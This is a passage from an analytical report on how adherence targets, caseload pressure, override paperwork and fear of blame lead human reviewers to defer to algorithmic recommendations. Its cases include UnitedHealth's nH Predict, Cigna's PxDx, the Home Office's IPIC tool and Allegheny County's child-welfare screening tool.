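Suppose each of the ten patients has a predicted stay of 10 days, and one catches pneumonia and needs 15. The other nine then have 86 days between them instead of 90. A total gives the coordinator more freedom than a rule for each patient, since she can offset a long stay with short ones. But two patients with the same needs may fare differently because one reaches his discharge date in a month when her other patients have done well, and the other in a month when she is already over the total.

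Under the 2023 document, the total included "short stays", which were stays by patients who soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. Someone with a 10-day prediction who went back to hospital on day 3 would free up seven days for the others. Returning to hospital is often a bad medical outcome, but it would improve the coordinator's score. The 2022 document did not mention short stays. If the company left them out that year, the move from 3% to 1% tightened the target less than it appears.

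Luck has a large effect on totals for so few patients. If the predictions are right on average, patients' stays are independent, and individual stays vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 6 days, then the standard deviation of the total for ten patients is 6 × √10, or about 19 days. The limit is only 1 day above the expected total, so about 48% of ten-patient groups would exceed it by chance, even if every patient left on exactly the right day.

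| Patients in the group | Over a 3% limit by chance | Over a 1% limit by chance |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 44% | 48% |
| **100** | 31% | 43% |
| **1,000** | 6% | 30% |

These figures assume an average prediction of 10 days and a spread of 6 days. Both are illustrative, and naviHealth has published no figure for the spread. One coordinator who spoke to the reporters had 27 patients at a time. With stays of about 17 days, that would mean about 48 discharges a month, so the monthly figures in the presentation would have been quite noisy.

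To be 95% sure of meeting the 1% limit in a given month, a coordinator with 50 patients predicted to stay 10 days each would have to aim for an average stay about 1.3 days below the prediction. If these shorter stays were then added to the database, future predictions would fall, and so would the next limit. naviHealth has not disclosed enough about its data to show whether this happened.

### UnitedHealth's answer

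UnitedHealth says that none of this decides whether a patient keeps his coverage, and that nH Predict is a planning tool. A coordinator who knows roughly when a patient will leave can arrange home care, order a walking frame or find him somewhere else to live, and some former employees agreed that the tool was useful for this. Allysia Druga, a vice president of naviHealth, stated under penalty of perjury that the company does not use the tool to deny care, and that only physicians deny care, based on Medicare's criteria.

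The company also disputes the importance of the target. A spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the target used company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. The spokesperson said that supervisors would look more closely at the reasons if a coordinator missed it, but would not apply it to an individual patient or judge anyone by it alone. UnitedHealth has told the court that its medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied, and has agreed to produce documents to show this.

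If all of that is right, only physicians could deny care, and they had no target to meet. A coordinator worried about meeting her target might refer a patient she could have approved herself, but a physician who reads the file afresh will approve the care if the patient meets the criteria. Too many referrals would waste physicians' time, but patients would not lose care they were entitled to.

The company's use of the word "company-wide" also matters. Across 100,000 patients, chance would almost never push the total 1% above an unbiased prediction, so managers could take an excess of that size as a sign that patients had become sicker, facilities were delaying discharges or the model had gone wrong. But the goals document set the target for a case manager, and one coordinator's results vary far too much by chance for a 1% threshold to be a useful measure of her work.

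The physician's review protects patients only if it is independent of the prediction and of how the coordinator presents the case, and there is some evidence that it is not. In 2021, coordinators in at least two states complained in internal messages that physicians had cut off coverage for patients the coordinators had marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare treats as skilled care. A supervisor told staff that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." naviHealth said that it was unaware of the complaints and that it trains physicians to read all the documents in a case.

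A physician also cited the prediction in at least one case. In June 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave a Wisconsin nursing home in 16.6 days. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that estimate when arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17, when she could not dress or use the toilet without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". Walter was on another insurer's plan, and her case came before both the takeover and the known targets, so it is not evidence of their effect. But it shows that the prediction entered the reasoning even with a physician's signature and an individual file.

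naviHealth's rules could also narrow a coordinator's power to approve. Until November 2023, staff who screened requests for admission had to send certain groups to a physician, including most permanent nursing-home residents, even if they would have approved them. A current and a former employee said that physicians nearly always refused such requests. The company disputed this, said it did not know its denial rates, and explained that complicated cases needed a doctor. It then gave frontline staff more discretion after an internal review.

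The documents show that naviHealth included the target in individual goals and that managers tracked it. They do not show how often it changed a recommendation, or how many patients lost care they should have had. UnitedHealth's sworn statements describe the official procedure in detail, but a person can follow that procedure while giving the prediction too much weight.

### What the Senate investigators found

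The Senate subcommittee's majority staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. They found that UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care (care in a facility after a hospital stay) in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities alone, the refusal rate rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022. The company's refusal rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%.

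These figures measure refusals to admit patients, although they are often quoted as proof of what nH Predict did. The 3% and 1% targets concerned how long patients stayed once admitted. The increase also began before 2022, the first year for which a target is documented. Several other things were changing at the time, and UnitedHealthcare was testing software to speed up reviews. One internal committee recorded in its minutes that a model had sped up handling and increased denials, and it attributed the extra denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed.

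The Senate staff treat 2022 as the first full year in which naviHealth managed skilled nursing requests for UnitedHealthcare, but UnitedHealth says naviHealth began providing some of these services in July 2019. The Senate report cites Ross and Herman's articles on the performance goals, so it doesn't independently confirm their reporting.

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, returned to the subject in a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. They wrote that insurers' employees "may have been pressured to hew to machine-generated recommendations" (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). They cited new reports by the health department's inspector general, which used data from June 2024. UnitedHealthcare refused 12.9% of requests for skilled nursing facilities that month, about the same as in 2022, and reversed 99.7% of the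 refusals that patients or providers appealed.

A reversal rate that high suggests that many refusals were mistakes. It doesn't show what share of all refusals were wrong, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some may send documents the first reviewer never saw. The letter also reports that naviHealth refused nursing-home residents more than three times as often as other members. By June 2024, frontline staff had been free to approve such residents for about seven months, so restoring their discretion had evidently not closed the gap, whatever its cause.

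The senators asked for records from 2023 onwards, including how many patients won an appeal and then received another notice ending their coverage. They also asked what UnitedHealthcare had done since October 2025 to stop predictive tools from unduly influencing clinicians. The answers would be more useful than the admission figures for judging the target, because they concern patients already in a facility.

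### The Lokken lawsuit

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, in a case named after the estate of Gene Lokken. They want to represent everyone in the company's Medicare Advantage plans who lost benefits because of nH Predict. Their lawyers, Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues (2026), allege in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* that the company judges coordinators directly on their adherence to the tool and disciplines or dismisses those who deviate. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true.

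In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the accompanying duty of good faith survived. They depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A court could decide that without judging whether a 1% target is a sensible way to manage nurses.

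The lawyers asked for records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its staff. UnitedHealth objected that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected that argument in its *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, and called documents about the coordinators "directly relevant". The company must produce evaluation, pay and disciplinary records going back to November 2017 for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care. The court refused a broader request for every naviHealth employee's disciplinary file.

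The order concerns what evidence the two sides must exchange, so it doesn't mean the court believes the allegations. The starting date is still useful because it allows a comparison of incentives before naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare in 2019, after it began, and after the 2020 takeover.

The personnel files may not give a clear answer. Julie Karger, a human resources director at UnitedHealth, said in a sworn statement that they generally leave out managers' notes and informal reprimands. The code for a dismissal may show only that it was "involuntary". A coordinator's file might therefore record that she left in April 2023 without indicating whether her length-of-stay figures were the reason. Written goals, bonus rules and the monthly scores would be better evidence of *K*.

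The patients say they overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised reviews. By 17 August 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) asks the court to refuse because the company waited too long. Expert reports were weeks away, and the patients' lawyers had not yet asked the court to let the case proceed on behalf of all affected members.

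### When encouraging adherence is defensible

Most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues would have done better if they had followed the algorithm more often, and so would most of the Swedish employment caseworkers. An organisation with evidence like that has a reason to discourage staff from departing from the model's advice.

In 2008 the fashion chain Zara tested a model for setting clearance prices in its Belgian and Irish stores. Felipe Caro and Jérémie Gallien reported in *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (2012) that the model raised clearance revenue by about 6%. However, Zara's country managers kept the final say over prices and often departed from the model's recommendations.

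*Believing in Analytics* (2023), by Caro and Anna Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, examines how Zara dealt with this. The company showed managers a performance figure and then added a reference point for judging it, and adherence rose. The managers could still set a different price. The changes were closer to the feedback that helped people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues than to a limit on departures, because they gave managers a better idea of when their own judgement was costing money.

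A penalty can also be justified if people overrate their own judgement. Suppose a caseworker believes the probability that the tool is wrong is two in three when it is really one in three. With *B* at 10 and *C* at 5, she should depart from the tool's advice only when the true probability is above one in three. A penalty of 5 for departing raises her threshold to a believed probability of two in three, which corresponds to a true probability of one in three. The same penalty would prevent good decisions by a colleague whose estimates are accurate, so a manager needs to know how well staff judge the tool before setting a penalty.

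The penalty also has to stay well below *B*, so that a worker with strong evidence still departs from the model's advice. Swedish caseworkers, for example, departed from it when a jobseeker was about to start a job. If the penalty had been large enough to stop them, people would have ended up on programmes they didn't need.

Encouraging staff to follow a model is easier to defend when the model predicts what the organisation is trying to achieve and when mistakes soon become visible. Zara's model was designed to increase revenue, and sales showed the result within weeks. nH Predict estimates how long similar patients stayed, but the coordinator has to consider whether a particular patient still needs skilled care. naviHealth could not point Ross and Herman to any peer-reviewed study of the accuracy of its predicted discharge dates, and former staff said they did not always find out what happened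 to patients after discharge.

It also matters who pays for a mistake. If a Zara manager followed a bad recommendation, the company lost money on some coats, so it had good reason to find out why. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for her nursing home care before she could put weight on the leg. Her family kept her there and faced a bill of almost $40,000. The algorithm had predicted a stay of 15 days, but she needed nearly three months. A judge eventually ordered the insurer to pay, but only because her daughter kept appealing after losing twice.

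## How workload and speed targets reduce checking

naviHealth's target named the algorithm's prediction, but a target can favour agreement without mentioning the tool at all. Accepting a recommendation is usually quicker than reviewing it, so a caseworker who has to finish more cases in the same hours will probably accept more of them without checking.

### A day of 450 minutes

Suppose a caseworker has 450 minutes for casework in a day. She needs 5 minutes to accept a recommendation and 25 to review a case fully. If she has *n* cases and reviews *r* of them, her day is full when

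25*r* + 5(*n* − *r*) = 450

so the most she can review is (450 − 5*n*) / 20, rounded down.

| Cases in the day | Full reviews | Accepted without review | Expected errors among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **18** | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| **30** | 15 | 15 | 1.5 |
| **45** | 11 | 34 | 3.4 |
| **60** | 7 | 53 | 5.3 |

The last column assumes that the tool is wrong in 1 case out of 10 and that she picks the cases to review at random. When her caseload rises by half, from 30 to 45, the number of errors in cases she does not review more than doubles.

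Her agreement rate rises too. If she catches every error in the cases she reviews and overrides nothing else, she agrees with the tool 95% of the time when she has 30 cases and about 98% when she has 45.

Reviews look like a poor use of time if only closed cases count. The caseworker spends 200 extra minutes on ten reviews to find one error, and in that time she could have accepted 40 more recommendations. She can do better by choosing which cases to review, such as all those where the tool recommends stopping a benefit, but with 45 cases she has time for only 11 reviews.

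### Experiments with timers and queues

The arithmetic assumes that hurried workers stop checking rather than check faster. Several experiments have put people under time pressure while they used AI advice.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, and two weeks later judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

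The countdown raised their average reliance on the AI system from 0.48 to 0.54, on a 0-to-1 scale similar to the weight of advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) in each condition. These mistakes were larger with the countdown, missing the true figure by an average of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. But 19 cases in each condition are too few to be sure that the countdown affected the size of the mistakes or left their frequency unchanged.

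Relying more on the system under time pressure may have been sensible, because the experts' own estimates were less accurate when they were hurried. When they worked alone, their average error was 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the system's help, the errors were 11.7 and 12.2 points. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that time pressure on real pathologists usually comes from having many cases rather than a countdown on each one.

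A 2025 laboratory experiment, *Algorithm Reliance* by Snyder, Keppler and Leider, came closer to a real queue. Participants made recommendations in five rounds of simulated customer service, and their earnings depended on their choices. They were more willing to use an algorithm's advice when the workload was heavy. Compared with people who had no algorithm, those with a good one made better recommendations and those with a poor one made slightly worse ones. According to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency*, the roughly 400 participants were reluctant to use the algorithm's suggestions to make fast decisions, so having an algorithm didn't always speed them up.

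Two older experiments measured reliance on bad advice directly. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens using logical rules. An AI assistant recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between periods with and without timers on the screen. Those who saw the advice together with the question followed wrong or inferior advice 56% of the time with timers and 51% without, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked with a timer kept up their faster pace after it disappeared, which may have hidden some of the effect. In the second experiment, 316 people had timers either throughout or not at all, and the timers significantly increased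 reliance on bad advice. Under time pressure, people who had to answer before they saw the recommendation followed bad advice less often, but they took longer.

These experiments are better evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on advice in general than that it makes them especially likely to accept wrong advice. People in a hurry give the tool more weight, and if they can't tell when it is wrong, they also accept more of its errors. The harm then depends on how good the tool is. The general effect isn't universal, since Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people relied on automation less when time was short.

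Extra time does not guarantee more checking. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake deliberated for longer but tended to follow wrong AI advice more often.

### Cigna's batch denials

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna could agree with a computer's result in about a second, according to company documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described in 2023. The system, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), flags any claim that doesn't match Cigna's list of accepted tests and treatments for particular illnesses.

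Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it for medical reasons, so the flagged claims went to Cigna's medical directors. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it takes "all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At four minutes per claim, the same claims would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time for the two months. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that period. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had cleared.

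The speed of the process changed which claims were worth denying. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without question. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Staff estimated the company would turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. If the executives' figure is right, reviewing those claims individually would have cost more than the denials saved.

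One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test that Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had in 2021. The test showed that he had a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary", and a second Cigna doctor rejected his appeal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so the company would never learn of most mistakes.

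Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment, although a patient could still be left with the bill.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, defended it by saying that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that checking each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. This argument is reasonable if the diagnosis and procedure codes are enough to decide a claim, but van Terheyden's claim depended on his medical record.

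### The productivity dashboard

Cigna also tracked its doctors' work on cases that called for individual review. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) examined spreadsheets from January and February 2022 that the company had shared with more than 70 medical directors. Each type of case had a "handle time", such as four minutes for a prior authorization, which is a request to approve treatment in advance. Cigna said these were the average times its doctors took, but former medical directors said the times were limits.

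The recommendations in these cases came from nurses instead of software, but the doctors faced a similar choice. Debby Day, who worked at Cigna for more than 15 years, said a doctor could paste in the denial wording a nurse had prepared and go on to the next case. She and another former medical director said colleagues called this "click and close". Cigna said it was unaware of the term and would not tolerate the practice.

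The dashboard gave each doctor a score. Rucker and Armstrong found that they could reproduce 87% of the scores with a simple formula:

score = (number of cases × time allotted per case) / time worked

By this formula, a doctor who handled only prior authorizations would have to average about 5.7 minutes per case to reach 70%. In October 2020, Cigna put Day on a performance improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%, slightly below the median, and warned that she could lose her job if she failed.

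Day was slow partly because she found mistakes. In one file, a nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck as unnecessary, but the patient had injured a hip and needed the scan. Under the formula, correcting that file earned Day no more than approving the nurse's mistake would have. Day, who retired in 2022, said that she and others had asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, and that nobody would tell them.

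Cigna described Day as a "disgruntled former employee" and said it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing. It denied that doctors' pay depended on handle times or denials. But in a 2019 email, Day's manager listed case volume among the factors that determined raises, bonuses and stock awards. The company said the copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, without saying how, and that it was reassessing the dashboard's use.

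Cigna also argued that a doctor who only wanted to work fast would approve everything, because a denial requires a closer review and a letter. That would be true if doctors had to write the denials themselves, but the former medical directors said that nurses had already written them, which made it quicker to agree. A speed target favours whichever decision takes less work, and preparing a decision in advance can make it the quicker one.

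Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge in California dismissed their claims for denied benefits in March 2025 but let them amend those claims. The judge allowed some plaintiffs to pursue claims for unfair competition and for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge did so because Cigna itself required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

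A third plaintiff dropped out under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, leaving two. Twelve days later, the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the parties were sharing witness interviews with a similar case in Connecticut. They proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent all affected patients, with the last brief on it due in March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

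### Unemployment claims without a backlog

Cigna's records show how fast the doctors worked, but not how much better their decisions would have been with more time. A trial in Colorado gives some indication. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with the state agency that decides unemployment insurance claims. Citing earlier research, they argue that heavy caseloads make decisions less accurate and less consistent, creating a "benefits roulette" in which the outcome may depend more on who handles the claim than on its facts.

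Adjudicators often have to find out why someone left a job. The tool suggests topics to follow up and drafts questions for the worker or the employer, but it does not recommend a decision. Eight adjudicators with no backlog to clear wrote 788 sets of questions for old claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it.

The agency's quality assurance team then compared different sets of questions for the same claim without knowing the source of each set. In 56% of comparisons, they preferred the questions adjudicators had written without the tool during the trial to those the agency had originally sent. They preferred the original questions in 26%. The adjudicators may have written better questions in the trial because they had more time. But the agency did not choose the eight adjudicators at random, so they may have been unusually skilled, and they knew researchers were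 studying them.

The tool saved an average of only four seconds per set of questions, which could be due to chance. It helped adjudicators finish some easy claims sooner, but on complicated ones they spent the time editing its draft. It didn't measurably improve the average quality of the questions, but it may have made quality more even, since two adjudicators whose unaided work was weaker caught up with the others when they used it.

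Adjudicators sent the tool's draft unedited only 22% of the time, and Magesh and colleagues found no evidence that they relied on it too much. The trial can't show whether they would have edited as carefully with a queue of claims waiting. One adjudicator expected the tool to be most useful "during times of a backlog", when adjudicators would have the least time to correct its drafts.

### The work that tools add

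A tool can take up caseworkers' time as well as save it. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) spent two years observing a child-welfare agency whose caseworkers had to collect information about families and enter it into several algorithms. When the algorithms worked badly, caseworkers had to do "repair work" (Saxena and Guha's term) within their existing hours, fixing the disruption to their decisions and to the agency's procedures. One simple tool led to better outcomes for families, but only after the agency had invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly.

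Small tasks add up when they apply to every file. If a tool requires two more minutes of data entry in each of 30 cases, the caseworker with 450 minutes loses an hour and can review 12 cases instead of 15.

### Delay and saved time

Reviewing everything would also hurt claimants. If 45 cases arrive each day and the caseworker has time to fully review only 18, the queue grows by 27 a day and reaches 270 after ten working days. Magesh and colleagues note that the share of American unemployment benefits paid on time fell from 90% to 52% during the pandemic. Someone without an income may suffer more from weeks of waiting than from a small risk of error, especially if the tool recommends paying. The case for speed is weaker when the tool recommends stopping a benefit, because a quick decision can leave the claimant with nothing.

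A good tool could in principle reduce both delay and errors by leaving more time for difficult cases. If it organises the file so well that a full review takes 20 minutes instead of 25, a caseworker with 30 cases can review 20 of them instead of 15. But if her manager then gives her 45 cases, she can again review only 15, which is a third of her cases instead of the half she reviewed before she had the tool.

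There is little evidence that agencies or insurers give reviewers the time these tools save. In the Colorado trial there was almost no time to reallocate, and Magesh and colleagues observed that companies selling such tools demonstrated them by talking almost exclusively about processing speed. PxDx saved doctors a great deal of time, yet in the same two months Cigna allotted four minutes to a prior authorization on its dashboard.

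Cigna treats efficiency as a financial goal in its current plans. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Cigna unveils $3B productivity initiative, including use of AI*, reports that executives told investors in September that the company would automate processes and make employees more efficient. The initiative could give some reviewers more time per case, but a company that promises savings in dollars has a reason to cut staffing costs or raise caseloads instead. To find out which happens, researchers would have to record how many cases each worker handles, and how many she reviews fully, before and after the company introduces a tool.

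## Approval steps, written reasons and blame

A caseworker who has time to review a file may still accept a recommendation she thinks is wrong. Overriding the tool usually takes extra steps, and it makes her easier to blame if the decision turns out badly. Both deterrents can exist in an office that has never set performance targets.

### What it takes to disagree

To keep paying Peter Hale's benefit, Ruth Amis had to record an override, whereas agreeing with the tool would have taken a second. Suppose her office also requires a written reason, which takes her 4 minutes, and a supervisor's approval, which takes another 8 because she has to find him and explain the case. The paperwork for her 14 overrides that month would then take 168 minutes, enough time for nearly seven full reviews. This is a small version of the penalty *K* that an adherence target imposes. If a correct override is worth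 10, a mistaken one −5 and the paperwork −2, she overrides the tool only when she thinks it has more than a 47% chance of being wrong, compared with 33% without the paperwork.

Some overrides are easier to explain in writing than others. Amis can type "back pay, see employer's letter" in a few seconds. A colleague who doubts a flag because the claimant sounded honest has to put an impression into words and may have to defend it later. This extra difficulty can be useful, since impressions are often poor grounds for overriding a tool. But if the office offers a fixed list of reasons and back pay isn't on it, Amis's well-founded override becomes harder to record than a bad one that fits the list.

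A supervisor who must approve each override can catch mistakes. Suppose caseworkers want to make 100 overrides, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. Without an approval step, they correct 60 errors and add 40, for a net gain of 20. A supervisor who approves 54 of the right overrides and 16 of the wrong ones raises the gain to 38. But if caseworkers don't request half of each kind because asking is too much trouble, the gain falls to 19, slightly less than without an approval step. The supervisor won't notice the loss, because supervisors see only the requests that reach them.

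Listing overrides in a monthly report takes none of a caseworker's time, but it affects which of her errors her manager finds. Suppose a caseworker, Amis, is wrong in 2 of her 14 overrides and in 4 of the 46 cases where she agreed with the tool. A manager who opens only the override files finds the 2 errors and misses the other 4. Even if he treats every error he finds the same way, Amis will learn that only overriding the tool gets her into trouble.

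### The Home Office's immigration tool

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which immigration cases staff should act on next, and how. It uses "business rules" to include or exclude records, then returns the results in order of priority. A member of staff then accepts or rejects each recommendation.

The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents about IPIC after a year of freedom-of-information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain their decision when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that targets and a backlog of cases give officials every reason to approve recommendations without looking at them critically.

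The Home Office's reply appears in *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information. The department said that there were "no targets on levels of accept and rejects" and that it encouraged staff to reject a recommendation if the action was inappropriate. It also said that a person reviewed every recommendation where a decision would affect an irregular migrant. After accepting a recommendation in IPIC, staff still have to enter the action in the main casework system to carry it out.

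That last point weakens the comparison between an explanation and a click. An official who accepts a recommendation has more work to do afterwards, while one who rejects it may only have to write a line. But the work that follows an acceptance is the casework the office exists to do, and it probably counts towards the official's output, whereas explaining a rejection is extra work. Officials could also have targets for the number of cases, even though they have none for accepting recommendations.

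The regulator accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC after reading the material the department had withheld. But it was deciding whether the department could keep parts of its documents secret, not whether the unequal steps discouraged officials from rejecting recommendations. The Home Office could test this by no longer requiring a randomly chosen group of officials to explain their rejections, then comparing how often they and the other officials reject recommendations.

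The two sides also disagree about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office says IPIC only suggests which case to take up next, never whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International points to training materials that mention bail conditions, deportations and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens who lived in the UK before Brexit stay there. Even on the department's account, an official who wrongly accepts a recommendation could start enforcement action against someone whom staff would otherwise have left alone.

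On 18 August 2025 Privacy International took its objections to the regulator in its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, which also covers a tool for reviewing the electronic monitoring of migrants. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), prepared for the Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, still lists IPIC among the Home Office tools in trial or in use.

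### Default referrals in Allegheny County

When a risk score triggers a default decision at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, only an intake supervisor, not the screener, can override it. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), published by the county's Department of Human Services, describes two such defaults. A "high-risk protocol" sets the decision to "investigate" for the highest-risk reports, and a "low-risk protocol" sets it to "do not investigate" for reports with a score of 12 or less in which every child is at least seven. Other reports have no default. The county says that supervisors override the defaults "regularly".

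Older figures support this. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), staff overrode the high-score default in 39% of cases between December 2016 and November 2018. Counsellors in Polish job centres, who had to justify changes in writing, overrode their program in fewer than 1% of cases. An approval step therefore need not stop staff from overriding a default. Allegheny's supervisors may have been willing to approve overrides because the county had too few investigators to follow up every report, and declining one left more time for the others. The freedom to override also let staff reject many of the wrong labels during the hotline's technical fault.

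The 61% figure leaves out requests that screeners never made. A screener who thinks an investigation is unnecessary but expects her supervisor to refuse a request will probably leave the default in place, and the county will count her as agreeing.

Some workers had reasons for such caution. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed hotline staff and watched them work. How much staff relied on the score depended partly on what they knew about the family, what they thought the tool could do, and pressure from the organisation. They knew that the department monitored how often they disagreed with the tool, and said they felt they should not disagree too often. The 61% is the department's own measure of agreement, which it calls the "concurrence rate". That doesn't mean it punished anyone for a low rate. But a worker who hasn't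 been told what the rate is for may fear punishment, and that fear can affect whether she requests an override.

Allegheny County still uses the tool, which its Department of Human Services describes in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* as supporting professional judgement, not replacing it.

### Why errors against advice are easier to blame

If a screener turns down a report with a risk score of 20 and the child is later badly hurt, an inquiry will find the score in the file and ask why she ignored it. If the score was 3, she can reply that the county's model also rated the risk as low. She may have read the report just as carefully in both cases.

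McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, modeled this difference mathematically. A worker chooses between a safe action, such as detaining a defendant, and a risky one, such as releasing him. She wants the same results as her employer, except that a mistake is worse for her if she made it against the algorithm's recommendation.

The same model fits Hale's claim if the office regards stopping a flagged payment as safe and continuing it as risky. A wrongful stop does harm *H*, a wrongful payment loses *L*, and Amis should stop the claim only if the probability of overpayment is above *H* / (*H* + *L*). Now suppose that she also expects blame *D* if she pays a flagged claim and it proves to be overpaid. She will stop the claim whenever the probability is above

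*H* / (*H* + *L* + *D*)

If *H* is 3 and *L* is 1, the threshold without blame is 0.75, so Hale keeps his benefit with a score of 0.72. If *D* is 1, the threshold falls to 0.6 and he loses his benefit, although his claim has not changed.

Amis is blamed only if she turns out to be wrong. Once she had spoken to Hale and seen his employer's letter, she was almost certain that he was entitled to the money, so blame would hardly have affected her decision. Paperwork takes her the same effort however certain she is. If a correct departure is again worth 10 and a mistaken one −5, blame of 10 for mistaken departures would require her to be 60% sure that the tool was wrong. A penalty of 10 on every departure would stop her even with proof. Blame therefore distorts doubtful cases most. It also gives her a reason to look for proof, if she has time to make the phone call.

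In the model, fear of blame makes the worker follow recommendations more often than the evidence justifies, so the employer loses information that only the worker has. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this loss can make decisions worse than they would be with no recommendation. One remedy they examine is for the algorithm to give no recommendation in borderline cases, where its advice is least informative and fear of blame influences the worker most.

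The model assumes that the worker judges the evidence correctly, so any extra agreement with the algorithm does harm. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied misjudged the evidence, and some fear of blame might have improved their decisions.

The risk of blame also depends on which way a worker departs from the model's advice. A judge who detains a harmless defendant is rarely blamed, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. Similarly, McLaughlin and Spiess note that a doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a lawsuit. In Allegheny, a supervisor who overrides the low-risk default and investigates may waste a visit, while one who overrides the high-risk default risks a child's death and a public inquiry. The high-risk default should therefore be harder to override, even when the approval steps are identical.

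### Judges with cover, and doctors in front of juries

A recommendation can also encourage a worker to take risks by letting her share the blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), the economist Alex Albright studied bail judges in Kentucky, who received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by about 40%. Albright argues that judges worry about visible mistakes, such as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime, and that a recommendation to release allowed them to share the blame for such mistakes. McLaughlin and Spiess cite the study as evidence that recommendations change how judges weigh risks.

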